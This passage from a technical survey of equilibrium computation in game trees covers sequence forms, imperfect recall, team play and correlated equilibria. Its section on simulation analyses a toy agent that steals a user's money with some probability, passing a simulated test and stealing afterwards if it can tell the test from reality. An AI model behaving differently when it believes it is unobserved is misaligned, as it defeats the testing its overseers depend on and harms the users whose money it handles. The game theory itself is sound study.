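| 5 | 63 | 16 and 8 | 23 and 11 | 0.017 s | 0.142 s |
| 6 | 127 | 16 and 128 | 23 and 43 | 0.71 s | 0.89 s |
| 7 | 255 | 256 and 128 | 87 and 43 | 25.4 s | 6.0 s |
| 8 | 511 | 256 and 32,768 | 87 and 171 | too large to store | 49.8 s |
| 9 | 1,023 | 65,536 and 32,768 | 343 and 171 | too large to store | 464.3 s |

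The table was faster in the smallest games. The algorithm takes fewer steps on the table because each step replaces a complete plan, changing several moves at once, while a step on the sequence form changes only one move. With seven moves per game, the sequence form needed about 192 steps on average and the table about 21, but the sequence form was still four times as fast because each of its steps updates a much smaller set of equations.

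These games were fairly easy for the table, since they have no chance moves and merging removes many plans. Faster hardware would have let it handle only slightly larger games, because with ten moves the second player would have 2^31 merged plans. The time for the sequence form also grew steeply, by a factor of about eight each time the tree doubled, but that growth is cubic, not exponential.

### Computing equilibria that the table defines

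Some equilibrium concepts are defined in terms of complete plans, so they might seem to require the table. One is normal-form perfect equilibrium, which is meant to exclude equilibria that survive only because the players never make mistakes. It is a limit, as a small number ε shrinks to zero, of strategies in which every plan has positive probability and any plan that is not a best response has probability at most ε.

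In two-player games, normal-form perfection rules out exactly the equilibria that use dominated plans. The bargaining equilibrium in which the buyer never pays 80 uses such a plan, so it is not normal-form perfect.

The algorithm of von Stengel, van den Elzen and Talman reaches a normal-form perfect equilibrium of a two-player game if its starting strategies give every move positive probability. Hou, Cao and Dang (2025), in *A Sequence-Form Characterization and Differentiable Path-Following Computation of Normal-Form Perfect Equilibria*, extend the approach to any number of players. They give every sequence a small minimum weight, chosen so that the minimums of a sequence's continuations add up to the sequence's own minimum. If a plan earns less than another, at least one of its sequences is not part of a best response, and in equilibrium that sequence gets only its minimum weight. The plan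 cannot be more probable than a sequence it contains, so its probability shrinks to zero as the minimums do. Hou and colleagues prove that the limits of these equilibria are exactly the normal-form perfect equilibria.

To compute one, they start from an artificial game with a known solution and follow a smooth path of solutions to the original game. They tested three versions on random three-player games, with 20 games of each size, and counted a run as failed if it exceeded a limit on time or steps. The best version solved every game with seven moves and two options per move, which gives 128 endings. It failed on a fifth of the games with eight moves and two options per move, and on four fifths of those with four moves and six options per move, which gives 1,296 endings.

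Hou and colleagues also solved games up to 40 moves deep, but those trees branch very little. *Two Sequence-Form Interior-Point Differentiable Path-Following Method to Compute Nash Equilibria* (Hou, 2026) uses the same family of games, and its system of equations has dimension 61 for 10 moves and only 241 for 40. In trees that branch fully, ordinary Nash equilibria were not much easier to compute. Hou's two methods solved all the three-player games with seven moves and two options, but with eight moves one method failed on 15 percent of the games and the other on 25 percent.

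Normal-form proper equilibrium is stricter about mistakes. If one plan earns less than another, its probability must be at most ε times that of the better plan, so larger mistakes must be much rarer than smaller ones. The definition compares every pair of plans. *Characterization and Computation of Normal-Form Proper Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games* (Hou, Cao and Dang, 2026) replaces these comparisons with comparisons between sequences. Each sequence's score is the most the player can earn in the whole game if the player commits to the moves in that sequence.

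An example from Hou and colleagues shows why the score has to cover the whole game. Player 1 can exit or continue. If it continues, it sees whether player 2 chose l or r, each with probability one half, and moves again. Exiting earns 3 on average. One of the moves after l contributes only 1 to player 1's expected payoff, but a player that commits to it can still play well after r. The move's score is therefore 3.5, higher than the 3 for exiting. They prove that applying the ε rule to these scores gives equilibria equivalent to the normal-form proper ones.

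This takes much more computation than finding perfect equilibria. In one set of test games, three players each move once and have three options, so there are only 27 endings and no player has more than 10 sequences, but the system of equations has dimension 360. The method sets minimum weights for groups of sequences as well as for single sequences, and the number of groups multiplies across parallel information sets, much as the number of plans does. Hou and colleagues also give an equivalent description of polynomial size. In their largest tests, with dimensions of 698 and 705, one of their two methods solved 19 of the 20 games of each size and the other solved none.

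### The tree still grows

The sequence form grows linearly with the size of the game tree, but the tree grows exponentially with the length of play. The sequence form removes only the extra growth that comes from combining moves into complete plans. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, each extra round multiplies the number of sequences by about four, so twenty rounds give each player about 733 billion. If two agents take turns sending one of 1,000 messages, the tree has 10^30 endings after only ten messages, and the sequence form needs a payoff for each.

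## What changes when an agent forgets, is copied or acts as part of a team?

The sequence form relies on perfect recall, which ensures that a single sequence leads to each information set. Some AI agents lack perfect recall because developers limit their memory, run copies that cannot communicate, or test them in simulations that they cannot tell from real use. The sequence form's equations then allow behaviour that no strategy can produce, and in some games even the table of complete plans leaves out the best strategy.

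### Equations that allow too much

Suppose a sales agent meets a business customer or a private customer with equal probability. With a business customer, the agent decides whether to run a credit check or end the conversation. If it runs the check, the software clears the agent's memory before the agent must offer a long or a short contract. With a private customer, the agent goes straight to the offer. It earns 1 for a long contract with a business customer or a short contract with a private one, and nothing otherwise.

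The agent has three decision points but only two information sets, because the two offers look the same to it. The sequence leading to the offer is "check" with a business customer and the empty sequence with a private one. If we write the usual equation for each sequence, we get:

r(check, long) + r(check, short) = r(check)

r(long) + r(short) = 1

These equations allow a weight of 1 on each of "check", "check, long" and "short", which would earn the agent 1 every time. But to earn that, the agent would have to match the contract to the customer without knowing which customer it has, so no real strategy earns more than 1/2 on average.

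A behaviour strategy has to offer the long contract with the same probability in both cases, which adds another condition:

r(check, long) = r(check) × r(long)

This condition multiplies two unknowns, so the problem is no longer a linear program.

### One draw before play, or a draw at each move

Kuhn's equivalence between mixed and behaviour strategies also fails. *On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (Fox, MacDermott and colleagues, 2023) shows this with a version of matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. Bob has to submit his move in advance and confirm it on the day, by which time he has forgotten it. He loses if the move he confirms is not the one he submitted.

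Say the winner gains 1 and the loser loses 1. With a mixed strategy, Bob can toss a coin before the game to choose between the plans "heads both times" and "tails both times". His moves always agree, so he breaks even on average whatever Alice does. With a behaviour strategy, he has to draw each move separately. The best he can do is toss a fair coin each time, but then his moves disagree half the time. He wins with probability 1/4 and loses with probability 3/4, for an average of −1/2.

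The game therefore has no Nash equilibrium in behaviour strategies. Bob can average at least 0 against any strategy Alice uses by choosing the better side twice, but Alice can hold him to −1/2 or less if he uses a behaviour strategy. In an equilibrium both would be playing best responses, so Bob's payoff would have to be at least 0 and at most −1/2, which is impossible. An equilibrium in mixed strategies still exists, because Nash's theorem applies to any finite table.

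Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Imperfect-Recall Games*, analyse a similar game about a forgetful penalty taker. They leave out mixed strategies because a player would need memory to carry the result of the first random draw through the game. Whether an AI agent can do this depends on how it is built. If the developer picks one of several deterministic networks at random and uses it for both moves, the choice of network links the moves, whereas a single network that samples each move afresh does not link them. A company that picks one of several forgetful sellers at random may therefore do better than it could with any single policy.

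### Meeting the same situation twice

Bob knows which of his two moves he is making, but a player can also be absentminded, which means that it can reach the same information set twice in one play and cannot tell whether it has been there before. The standard example is a driver who passes two identical motorway exits. In the version that Fox and colleagues use, the payoff is 0 for taking the first exit, 4 for taking the second and 1 for driving past both.

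If the driver continues with probability c at each exit, the average payoff is

4 × c × (1 − c) + 1 × c²

This is highest at c = 2/3, where the driver earns 4/3. But a pure strategy fixes one move per information set, so the table has only two plans, "exit", which pays 0, and "continue", which pays 1. No mixture of the two pays more than 1. The driver's best behaviour strategy therefore beats every mixed strategy, whereas the reverse is true for Bob. The normal form can thus leave out an absentminded agent's best strategy.

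### How hard the computation becomes

The driver's payoff is a polynomial in c. *A Bridge between Polynomial Optimization and Games with Imperfect Recall* (Gimbert, Paul and Srivathsan, 2020) shows a one-to-one correspondence between games with imperfect recall and polynomials in several variables. Finding the best strategy for a forgetful player can therefore be as hard as maximising an arbitrary polynomial.

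Koller and Megiddo also showed in 1992 that solving two-player zero-sum games is NP-hard if even one player has imperfect recall. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in the class NP, which includes many problems with no known polynomial-time algorithm.

The difficulty arises even with one player and a small tree. One example uses a logical formula made of clauses, each of which lists three variables and is true if at least one of them has the required value. The agent sees a randomly chosen clause and names one of its variables. It then forgets the clause, remembers only the variable, and declares it true or false. It wins if its answer makes the clause true. With 100 clauses, the tree has only 600 endings. An agent that remembered the clause could always win. A forgetful agent can be sure of winning only if a single assignment of values makes every clause true, and finding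 such an assignment is NP-hard.

Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023) show in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* that it is NP-hard to decide whether a single player can reach a given payoff, even if the tree is three moves deep, each information set has three moves and the player is never absentminded. Even an approximate answer is hard to compute. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, it is NP-hard to tell whether the player can reach a target or must fall short of it by a fixed margin, for any margin below 1/8.

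A two-player game with imperfect recall may have no Nash equilibrium in behaviour strategies. Tewolde and colleagues (2024) prove that deciding whether one exists, even approximately, is complete for a class that researchers believe to be harder than NP. Solving a problem in this class means determining whether some choice works against every possible reply. The result holds even for two-player zero-sum games without absentmindedness.

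### Which AI agents forget in this sense?

*Conditional Recall* (2025) splits perfect recall into three conditions: a player never forgets what it did, never forgets what it knew, and can always tell its past, present and future apart. Bob breaks the first condition and the driver breaks the third. An agent that never learned the buyer's value breaks none of them, because it has not lost any information.

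**Limited memory.** A seller that reads only the buyer's latest message lacks perfect recall if the same message could follow different earlier moves or observations by the seller. An agent with a short input still has perfect recall if it can reconstruct its own history from that input. Developers sometimes want an agent to forget. Tewolde and colleagues give the example of a driving assistant that takes over when the human makes a serious error. It has to judge how good the driver is but is not allowed to store information about that person. How much a player loses by forgetting varies from game to game. *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* (Berker, Tewolde and colleagues, 2024) finds that the gain from restoring a player's memory has no upper limit in general.

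**Simulation.** *Computing Game Symmetries and Equilibria That Respect Them* (2025) gives an example in which an agent manages a user's money and can invest it, earning 1, or steal it, earning 3. The user first runs the agent once in a simulation. If it steals there, the user drops it and it earns 0. The agent can't tell the simulation from reality, so it steals with the same probability p in both. It passes the test with probability 1 − p and then earns 1 + 2p on average, so its expected payoff is (1 − p)(1 + 2p). This is highest at p = 1/4, where it equals 9/8. With two tests in a row, the expected payoff would be (1 − p)²(1 + 2p), which is highest at p = 0, so the agent would never steal.

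This agent is absentminded because the same player faces both the test and the real decision in a single play. If an agent faced either a test or a real task, but never both in one play, it would lack information but have nothing to forget. An agent that could recognise the test would have perfect recall, and it would invest in the test, steal afterwards and earn 3. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (2024) takes seriously the objection that a capable agent could always find out whether it is being simulated by running some randomly chosen experiment. It argues, however, that a simulation can be indistinguishable from reality, at least under certain conditions.

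**Copies.** A company might run the same recommendation system on many phones that can't communicate for a day. If the company wants to learn which content works, the copies should not all show the same thing, so each has to randomise. If the copies share a goal and a policy, they act as one absentminded player, who lacks perfect recall. Copies that play separate games for separate payoffs don't break perfect recall.

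In the investment example, requiring agents to share a policy lowers the amount they can earn. Suppose two agents form a team, and chance decides which one faces the simulation and which one handles the real money. If both must use the same policy, they again earn at most 9/8. If their policies can differ, one agent can always invest and the other can always steal. Half the time, the agent that invests faces the simulation and the agent that steals handles the real money, so the team averages 3/2.

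**Teams.** Even if each member of a team remembers everything it has seen, merging the members into one player can lose perfect recall, because that player "forgets" what one member saw whenever another moves. *Team Belief DAG* (2022) points out that if the members can share everything privately during play, the merged player has perfect recall and the sequence form works. We could also keep the members as separate players, but a Nash equilibrium would then rule out only profitable changes by one member at a time, a weakness shared by the agent form.

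### What teams can gain by planning together

Teammates who cannot talk during play can still agree on a joint plan beforehand. *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (Carminati, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the benefit with a game in which one team member sees a random bit and publicly announces a bit. A teammate and an opponent then each guess the random bit. The team gains 1 if the teammate is right and the opponent is wrong, and loses 1 otherwise.

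If the team members randomise separately, the most they can guarantee is −1/2. But they can secretly toss a coin before the game. On heads, the first member announces the true bit. On tails, it announces the opposite, and the teammate reverses what it hears. The teammate is always right, while the opponent learns nothing and is right half the time, so the team averages 0. In the merged game, the shared coin toss is a mixed strategy and separate randomising is a behaviour strategy.

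Celli and Gatti measured how much teams can lose without communication. In one of their games, an opponent picks one of m moves, a spy on the team sees it, and the other teammates must all pick that same move to win 1. With ten moves and two teammates besides the spy, the team earns 1 if it can communicate during play, 1/10 if it can only plan beforehand, and 1/100 if it can do neither. In their random test games, however, the loss was extremely small. The best team strategy can be computed in polynomial time if a mediator can pass messages during play, but computing it is NP-hard in the other two cases.

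### When forgetting does little harm

Bob forgets which move he submitted, but he remembers that he submitted one and has forgotten nothing else. Game theorists call this A-loss recall, which means that whenever a player confuses two histories, the confusion goes back to a single information set where the player made different moves.

A player with A-loss recall loses nothing if it draws a complete plan before the game and keeps to it, because it can work out its past actions from the plan. This is why Carminati and colleagues can compute mixed equilibria of zero-sum games with A-loss recall in polynomial time. Computation is harder with behaviour strategies. *Solution Concepts in A-Loss Recall Games* (Čermák, Bošanský and Pěchouček, 2016) shows that a player with A-loss recall can find a best response in polynomial time, but that problems related to finding the strategy with the best guaranteed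 payoff, or to deciding whether an equilibrium exists, are NP-hard.

Gimbert, Paul and Srivathsan (2025) enlarged the class of games with one forgetful player that have polynomial-time solutions. Suppose Alice sees a signal and moves, and then her teammate Bob moves without seeing anything. The merged player forgets the signal, so it does not have A-loss recall. But Bob's move depends on nothing that came before, so we can put it first. The merged player then chooses Bob's move, sees the signal and chooses Alice's move, and forgets only its own earlier choice. Each ending has the same probability as before because the same factors are multiplied in a different order. Their algorithm finds such a reordering, if one exists, in time proportional to the number of endings.

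If reordering is not enough, adding moves may help. The sales agent could choose its contract before it meets the customer, even though it might then end the conversation without using it. The new game has six endings instead of five, and it has A-loss recall. Gimbert and colleagues prove that such a conversion exists for every game without absentmindedness, but the new game can be exponentially larger. In one family of games whose size grows as n², the size of the smallest converted game grows at least as fast as 2^n.

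### A sequence form for teams

Carminati and colleagues instead restore perfect recall by changing who makes the decisions. They imagine a coordinator that sees only what all the team's members know. In poker, the coordinator sees the bets but not the private cards. Before a team member moves, the coordinator issues a prescription, a list with one move for each hand that member might hold. The member plays the move listed for its actual hand. When the coordinator sees the move, it can rule out every hand for which it prescribed a different move.

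The coordinator never forgets, so the usual methods apply to it. The team doesn't need to communicate during play, because its members draw one of the coordinator's complete plans beforehand and each works out the prescriptions privately.

The drawback is size. If b is the largest number of moves at any point, d is the depth of the tree, and k measures how much the team members' information differs, the coordinator's game can have up to b^(d(2k+1)) points. Much of this is repetition, because different histories can leave the coordinator with the same set of possible situations, called a belief. Carminati and colleagues merge these histories into a graph, the team belief DAG. Its constraints are linear and resemble those of the sequence form: the weights of the prescriptions at a belief add up to the total weight of all the ways of reaching it. For each team, the number of links in the graph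 is at most

(points in the original tree) × (b + 1)^(k+1)

The depth no longer appears in the exponent, but k does. If the only private information is one card per player and all moves are public, k is at most the number of team members times the number of possible cards. For a team of two with three cards and two moves at each point, k is at most 6 and the tree grows by a factor of at most 3^7 = 2,187. With 13 cards, that limit rises to 3^27, or about 7.6 trillion. In Texas hold'em with two teams of two, k can be as high as 2,652. Under the exponential time hypothesis, a common assumption about how long logic problems take to solve, some exponential growth in k is unavoidable. In tests, the method was much faster than earlier ones when k was low.

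### Settling for a local optimum

The conversions to A-loss recall and the team belief DAG do not cover absentminded players, which include the simulated investor and identical copies. For these players, researchers often look for a strategy that the agent cannot improve by changing its move on a single occasion, assuming it acts as before on every other one. Tewolde and colleagues call this a causal decision theory equilibrium, and one exists in every game. Under evidential decision theory, an agent considering a different move assumes it would make the same change every time it reaches that information set. Games with several players may have no equilibrium of this kind.

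Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, tested algorithms on 61 single-player problems, including simulated agents and searches under privacy rules. Gurobi, a commercial solver that searches for the best strategy overall, finished on 17 of them. It failed on simulation problems with more than about 100,000 points and on other problems with more than about 20,000. Two other methods search only for a local optimum. Projected gradient descent, which improves a strategy in repeated small steps, converged on 44 problems, and a version of regret matching, which favours moves that would have done better in the past, converged on 55. The regret-matching method solved a simulation problem with about four million points in seven minutes.

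In the reported cases where Gurobi finished, the local methods found equally good strategies, but they are not guaranteed to do so. Suppose an agent that forgets its first choice earns 2 for going right twice, 1 for going left twice, and nothing otherwise. As in the agent form, it may have to change both moves at once to gain, so a local method may stop at going left twice, however large we make the reward for going right twice.

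## Which kinds of equilibrium stay hard to compute?

For players with perfect recall, the sequence form describes a game compactly, but some kinds of equilibrium are hard to find in any representation. Linear programming makes it easy to find an equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games. But as Celli, Coniglio and Gatti (2019) note in *Computing Optimal Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Sequential Games*, many practical situations are not zero-sum and involve more than two players. AI agents that bargain, bid in auctions or trade in markets are usually in such situations.

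### Nash equilibria outside zero-sum games

For two-player general-sum games, von Stengel describes how to solve the sequence form's linear complementarity problem with Carlton Lemke's 1965 method. The method starts with an arbitrary guess at each player's strategy. Each player then responds to an opponent who plays the guessed strategy with probability z and their current strategy with probability 1 − z. When z is 1, the players respond only to the guesses, and their responses are easy to compute. When z reaches 0, they respond to each other's current strategies, so they are in a Nash equilibrium. Lemke's method moves from z = 1 to z = 0 along a path of short straight segments. Each corner of the path has only one way to continue and no corner repeats, so the path must eventually reach an equilibrium.

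However, the path can be very long. The Lemke–Howson algorithm, a closely related method for payoff tables, takes exponentially many steps on some specially constructed games, although von Stengel adds that this does not seem typical.

Problems with this structure belong to a class called PPAD, which consists of all problems that can be translated into the following one. Arrows join 2^n points into lines, and a fast program gives the next and previous point on a line, if there is one. Given a point where one line starts, we have to find a point where a line ends. Such a point must exist because the number of points is finite. Following the line from the known start will find one, but this may take about 2^n steps, and nobody knows a general method that is fast in all cases. A PPAD-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in the class, and a PPAD-complete problem is also in the class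 itself. A polynomial-time algorithm for one PPAD-complete problem would therefore give one for every problem in PPAD, including finding approximate fixed points of continuous functions.

Chen, Deng and Teng proved in a 2009 paper that finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player payoff table is PPAD-complete. Any such table can be written as a game tree of about the same size, in which one player moves and then the other moves without seeing the first move. The problem is therefore at least as hard for trees, and it is still in PPAD because path-following methods such as Lemke's can solve it. The difficulty comes from the equilibrium concept, so the sequence form does not remove it.

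This difficulty differs from NP-hardness, which usually concerns whether a solution exists, because a Nash equilibrium always exists. But finding a particular one, such as the equilibrium with the highest total payoff, is NP-hard even for a two-player table, as Gilboa and Zemel showed in 1989. The choice of equilibrium matters when agents compute their strategies separately, because they may settle on different ones, as in the bargaining game.

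With three or more players, a player's expected payoff contains products of several opponents' probabilities. The equilibrium conditions then become polynomial equations of higher degree, and Lemke's method no longer applies. Some three-player games with whole-number payoffs have only equilibria with irrational probabilities, so algorithms can only approximate them. Zero-sum payoffs don't make the problem easier. We can turn any two-player general-sum game into a three-player zero-sum game by adding a player who has no choices to make and whose payoff is minus the sum of the other two. The equilibria stay the same, so they are just as hard to find.

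### Adding a mediator

In 1974 Robert Aumann proposed a more permissive concept, the correlated equilibrium. A mediator draws a combination of plans, one for each player, from a joint distribution that everyone knows. It then privately recommends to each player that player's own plan. The players can disobey, but in equilibrium none gains by doing so. A Nash equilibrium is the special case in which the mediator draws the plans independently.

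Let σ be the joint distribution. For each player, each recommended plan p and each alternative plan q, the condition is

sum over the others' plans of σ(p, others) × [payoff(p, others) − payoff(q, others)] ≥ 0

The conditions for a correlated equilibrium are linear in the unknown probabilities σ. With a fixed number of players, a linear program can therefore find one in time polynomial in the size of the payoff table.

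In a game with several moves, the mediator can reveal its recommendations at different times, which gives different concepts:

- In a normal-form correlated equilibrium, the mediator tells each player its whole plan before the game starts.
- In an extensive-form correlated equilibrium, which von Stengel and Forges introduced in 2008, the mediator puts each recommended move in a sealed envelope. A player opens an envelope only when it reaches the information set where it has to make that move.
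- In a coarse correlated equilibrium, each player must decide before it sees any recommendation whether to commit to the mediator's plan or to use a plan of its own.

### A signalling game in which the three differ

Suppose a selling agent has an item that is sound or faulty with equal probability, and only the seller knows which. The seller sends the buyer a code, A or B. The code has no fixed meaning, and sending it does not itself change the payoffs. The buyer then buys at a set price or refuses. The seller gains 1 from any sale. The buyer gains 2 from a sound item and loses 3 on a faulty one. If the buyer refuses, both get 0.

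In a normal-form correlated equilibrium, the two agents never trade. A seller that knows its whole plan knows which code the mediator recommends for a sound item and which for a faulty one. It will send whichever code is more likely to lead to a sale, whatever the quality, so in equilibrium sound and faulty items must sell with the same probability, s. The buyer's average payoff is then s × (2 − 3) / 2 = −s/2. Since the buyer can get 0 by always refusing, s must be 0. The agents never trade in a Nash equilibrium either.

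Sealed envelopes make trade possible. The mediator chooses a code for a sound item and a code for a faulty one by separate coin tosses. It advises the buyer to buy only if the buyer receives the code for a sound item. A seller with a faulty item opens only the envelope for faulty items, so it does not know which code will lead to a sale. Either code works half the time, so the seller has no reason to disobey. A sound item always sells and a faulty one sells half the time, so the seller averages 3/4. The buyer averages 1/2 × 2 − 1/4 × 3 = 1/4. The item is sound with probability 2/3 when the advice is to buy, which makes buying worthwhile, and is certainly faulty when the advice is to refuse.

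A coarse correlated equilibrium can even separate the items perfectly. The mediator tosses a coin to choose the code for a sound item, assigns the other code to a faulty item, and advises the buyer as before. Only sound items sell, so the seller averages 1/2 and the buyer averages 1. A seller that opts out has to choose its codes without knowing how the coin landed, so it still sells half the time and gains nothing by opting out. This scheme would fail with sealed envelopes, because a seller that opened the envelope for a faulty item and found B would know that A sells.

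| What a player knows when it decides whether to obey | Seller's payoff | Buyer's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Its whole plan | 0 | 0 |
| The moves recommended so far | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| Only the distribution of plans | 1/2 | 1 |

The first row holds for every normal-form correlated equilibrium of this game, while the other two rows each describe one possible equilibrium. Players who know less when they decide whether to obey have fewer ways to profit from disobeying, so every normal-form correlated equilibrium is also an extensive-form one, and every extensive-form one is also coarse.

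The gap between the best coarse correlated equilibrium and the best correlated equilibrium can be arbitrarily large. Celli and colleagues give a small payoff table with a parameter k, in which the total payoff is (k + 1)/2 for the former and 1 for the latter. But the coarse concept relies on agents committing to follow their instructions, and a software agent that can read its instructions and then ignore them has not made that commitment. The extensive-form concept requires agents to communicate with the mediator during play. Celli and colleagues point out that this rules it out for bidders colluding in an auction where communication is illegal.

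### What each concept costs in a tree

The linear program for correlated equilibria has a variable for every combination of the players' plans, so its size again grows exponentially when we write it out for a game tree. Whether we can avoid this depends on which deviations we have to check.

In a coarse correlated equilibrium, a player that opts out knows nothing about the plan drawn for it, so it faces only the opponents' average behaviour. With two players, a single realization plan describes that behaviour. Celli and colleagues use this to write a program with only three more constraints than the two players have sequences in total. The program still has an unknown for every pair of plans, but an algorithm can generate these as needed. They can therefore find the coarse correlated equilibrium with the highest total payoff in polynomial time if there are two players and no chance moves.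 They prove that the problem is NP-hard with chance moves or a third player.

Huang and von Stengel showed in 2008 how to find one extensive-form correlated equilibrium in polynomial time for any number of players. Finding the best one can also be done in polynomial time for two players without chance moves, but it is NP-hard in games with chance moves or more than two players.

In a normal-form correlated equilibrium, a player can react to its entire recommended plan. The opponents' expected behaviour may differ for each of exponentially many recommendations, and no single realization plan covers them all. Von Stengel and Forges proved that finding the best normal-form correlated equilibrium of a game tree is NP-hard even with two players. Researchers have mostly used learning to approach the separate question of whether any such equilibrium can be found quickly.

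### Swap regret

Suppose an agent plays the same game for T rounds and then looks back. Its ordinary regret is how much more it would have earned, on average, with the best single plan. Its swap regret is how much more it would have earned by consistently replacing plans, for instance by using plan 7 whenever it used plan 3 and plan 2 whenever it used plan 5. In symbols,

swap regret = max over φ of (1/T) × sum over rounds t of [uₜ(φ(xₜ)) − uₜ(xₜ)]

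where xₜ is the agent's plan in round t, uₜ gives the payoff of each plan in that round, and φ is any rule that turns plans into plans. If the agent draws its plan at random, the terms in the sum are expected values. The seller in the signalling game has four plans, so there are 4^4 = 256 such rules.

If every player's swap regret is at most ε, their average play over all rounds is a normal-form correlated equilibrium up to an error of ε, whereas low ordinary regret leads only to a coarse correlated equilibrium. An algorithm that quickly reduces swap regret would therefore also find normal-form correlated equilibria quickly.

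Blum and Mansour gave such an algorithm for payoff tables in 2007. It needs about N/ε² rounds for N plans, which is far too many when N is exponential in the size of the tree. In 2023, Dagan and three co-authors, and independently Peng and Rubinstein, found algorithms whose number of rounds depends on the logarithm of N. For a tree of size m, this gives roughly m^(1/ε) rounds, the first bound for trees that is polynomial in m when ε is fixed.

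*A Lower Bound on Swap Regret in Extensive-Form Games* (Daskalakis, Farina and colleagues, 2024) compares this with the best known rates for weaker concepts. The last column below uses m = 1,000 and ε = 0.1 and ignores constants and logarithmic factors.

| Equilibrium that learning leads to | Rounds needed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Coarse correlated | m/ε² | 10^5 |
| Extensive-form correlated | m²/ε² | 10^8 |
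| Normal-form correlated | m^(1/ε) | 10^30 |

Allowing an error of 0.5 would reduce the last figure to about a million, but payoffs here lie between −1 and 1, so an equilibrium with that much error would be almost meaningless.

Daskalakis and colleagues prove that no learning algorithm can close this gap. An algorithm that has to work in every tree and against every opponent needs a number of rounds at least exponential in the smaller of m^(1/14) and (1/ε)^(1/6), up to constants. A number of rounds polynomial in both m and 1/ε is therefore not enough, however much computation the learner does between rounds.

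Their proof uses a very shallow game. The learner picks a branch, sees one of n observations and answers yes or no. A plan for one branch is a list of n answers, so there are 2^n possible lists. In each round, the environment chooses a list, and the learner's payoff is the number of answers on which the two lists agree, minus the number on which they differ, divided by n. Two lists chosen at random agree on about half the observations, so a learner with the wrong list gets a payoff close to zero. The learner also can't guess a random list before the environment has used it. The environment can therefore treat an enormous number of lists as separate rows of a payoff table, and Dagan and co-authors had already shown that swap regret falls slowly in large tables.

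The bound is asymptotic and is weak for trees of ordinary size. For a tree with a million points, m^(1/14) is only about 2.7. The bound also applies only to a learner facing an arbitrary opponent, so a method that is given the whole game could still find a normal-form correlated equilibrium quickly.

### Correlated equilibria can be as hard as Nash equilibria

Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues prove in *The Complexity of Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (version of November 17, 2026) that finding a correlated equilibrium of a polytope game is PPAD-hard, even with a constant number of players. In a polytope game, each player chooses a point in a polytope, and its payoff is linear in its own choice. Sequence-form games are a special case in which the points are realization plans. Researchers had long regarded correlated equilibria as easier to compute than Nash equilibria,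 because they are easier in games written as payoff tables.

A related game with quadratic payoffs shows why the problem is hard. Player 1 chooses a point x and player 2 chooses a point y. Player 1 wants x to be close to y, and player 2 wants y to be close to f(x), where f is a given continuous function. In a Nash equilibrium x = y = f(x), so x is a fixed point of f, and finding fixed points is PPAD-hard.

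A mediator only needs a list of points in which each point is a weighted average of the values of f at points on the list. Anagnostides and colleagues call such a list a fixed set. If f rotates a disc by a third of a turn, the corners of an equilateral triangle around the centre form a fixed set, although f moves all of them. A fixed set might therefore seem easier to find than a fixed point.

To prevent this, the proof replaces f with a slowed function that moves each point x only a small fraction of the way to f(x). If a few points form a cycle under the slowed function, they must lie close together, and f must move them all in nearly the same direction by nearly the same distance. The moves around a cycle add up to zero, so each move must be almost zero, and the points are almost fixed. General fixed sets can average over several points, so a single speed is not enough. The proof therefore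 combines copies of f at many speeds and requires the same weights to work for all of them, an idea that OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra supplied.

The theorem requires the algorithm to output a list of strategy combinations no longer than some polynomial in the size of the game, and the permitted error to be exponentially small. The limit on the list matters because long lists can be easy to produce. If we start anywhere and apply f about 1/ε times, the points we pass through form a fixed set with error ε. For errors that are only polynomially small, the hardness result for polytope games depends on the PCP for PPAD conjecture. OpenAI has announced a proof, but Anagnostides and colleagues still state the result as conditional.

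The result does not settle the question for game trees. The proof imitates the quadratic payoffs with linear ones by using polytopes whose constraints approximate the curve x² with many short line segments. The constraints on realization plans only require that the weights after a decision add up to the weight before it, and nobody has shown how to build the same construction from them. Anagnostides and colleagues list computing correlated equilibria in extensive-form games as an open problem.

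Some equilibria can be computed quickly even in games with many plans. The same six researchers showed in another 2026 paper that normal-form correlated equilibria can be computed efficiently in Markov games with a fixed number of players and rounds that end at a set time. In a Markov game, the players act in a shared environment and all see its current state, so these games lack the private signals that make poker and bargaining difficult.

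### Allowing fewer deviations

Since arbitrary rules φ cause the difficulty, researchers have looked for smaller sets of rules that still exclude most profitable deviations. In a linear correlated equilibrium, no player can gain by using a φ that acts linearly on realization plans. This concept is at least as strict as extensive-form correlated equilibrium, and stricter in some games.

The signalling game is one of them. The seller's plan has four weights that matter, two for the codes of a sound item and two for the codes of a faulty one. The rule "use the sound item's code for the faulty item too" copies the first two weights over the last two, so it is linear. A seller that follows this rule always sells its faulty items under the sealed-envelope scheme, so that scheme is not a linear correlated equilibrium. No other scheme with trade is one either, because faulty items would have to sell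 at least as often as sound ones, and the buyer would do better to refuse. So the linear and normal-form concepts give the same outcome in this game.

For example, the rule "for a faulty item, send A if the plan gives the same code for both qualities, and B otherwise" is not linear, because the new weights depend on products of the old ones.

In 2025, Daskalakis and four co-authors published efficient algorithms for learning linear correlated equilibria and for computing them directly. The direct method searches for a set of rules, one per player, that would yield a total gain whatever the players did. No such set exists, and for each candidate a subroutine finds strategies against which the rules yield no total gain. After polynomially many candidates, the method can combine these strategies into an equilibrium.

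Since payoffs are linear, the subroutine can use a distribution of strategies whose average stays the same when φ is applied, instead of a fixed point of φ. A simple way to approximate such a distribution is to start with any strategy x, apply φ repeatedly, and give equal weight to x, φ(x), φ(φ(x)) and so on. After M steps, applying φ once more changes the average only by the difference between the last strategy and the first, divided by M.

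The amount of computation depends on how many numbers we need to describe φ. A linear rule for a player with d sequences needs about d² numbers. A polynomial rule of degree k needs roughly d^k, which is manageable for small k. Zhang and colleagues gave efficient algorithms for such rules in 2025. An arbitrary rule needs a separate entry for every plan, so its description is exponentially long again.

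### Learners that an opponent can't exploit

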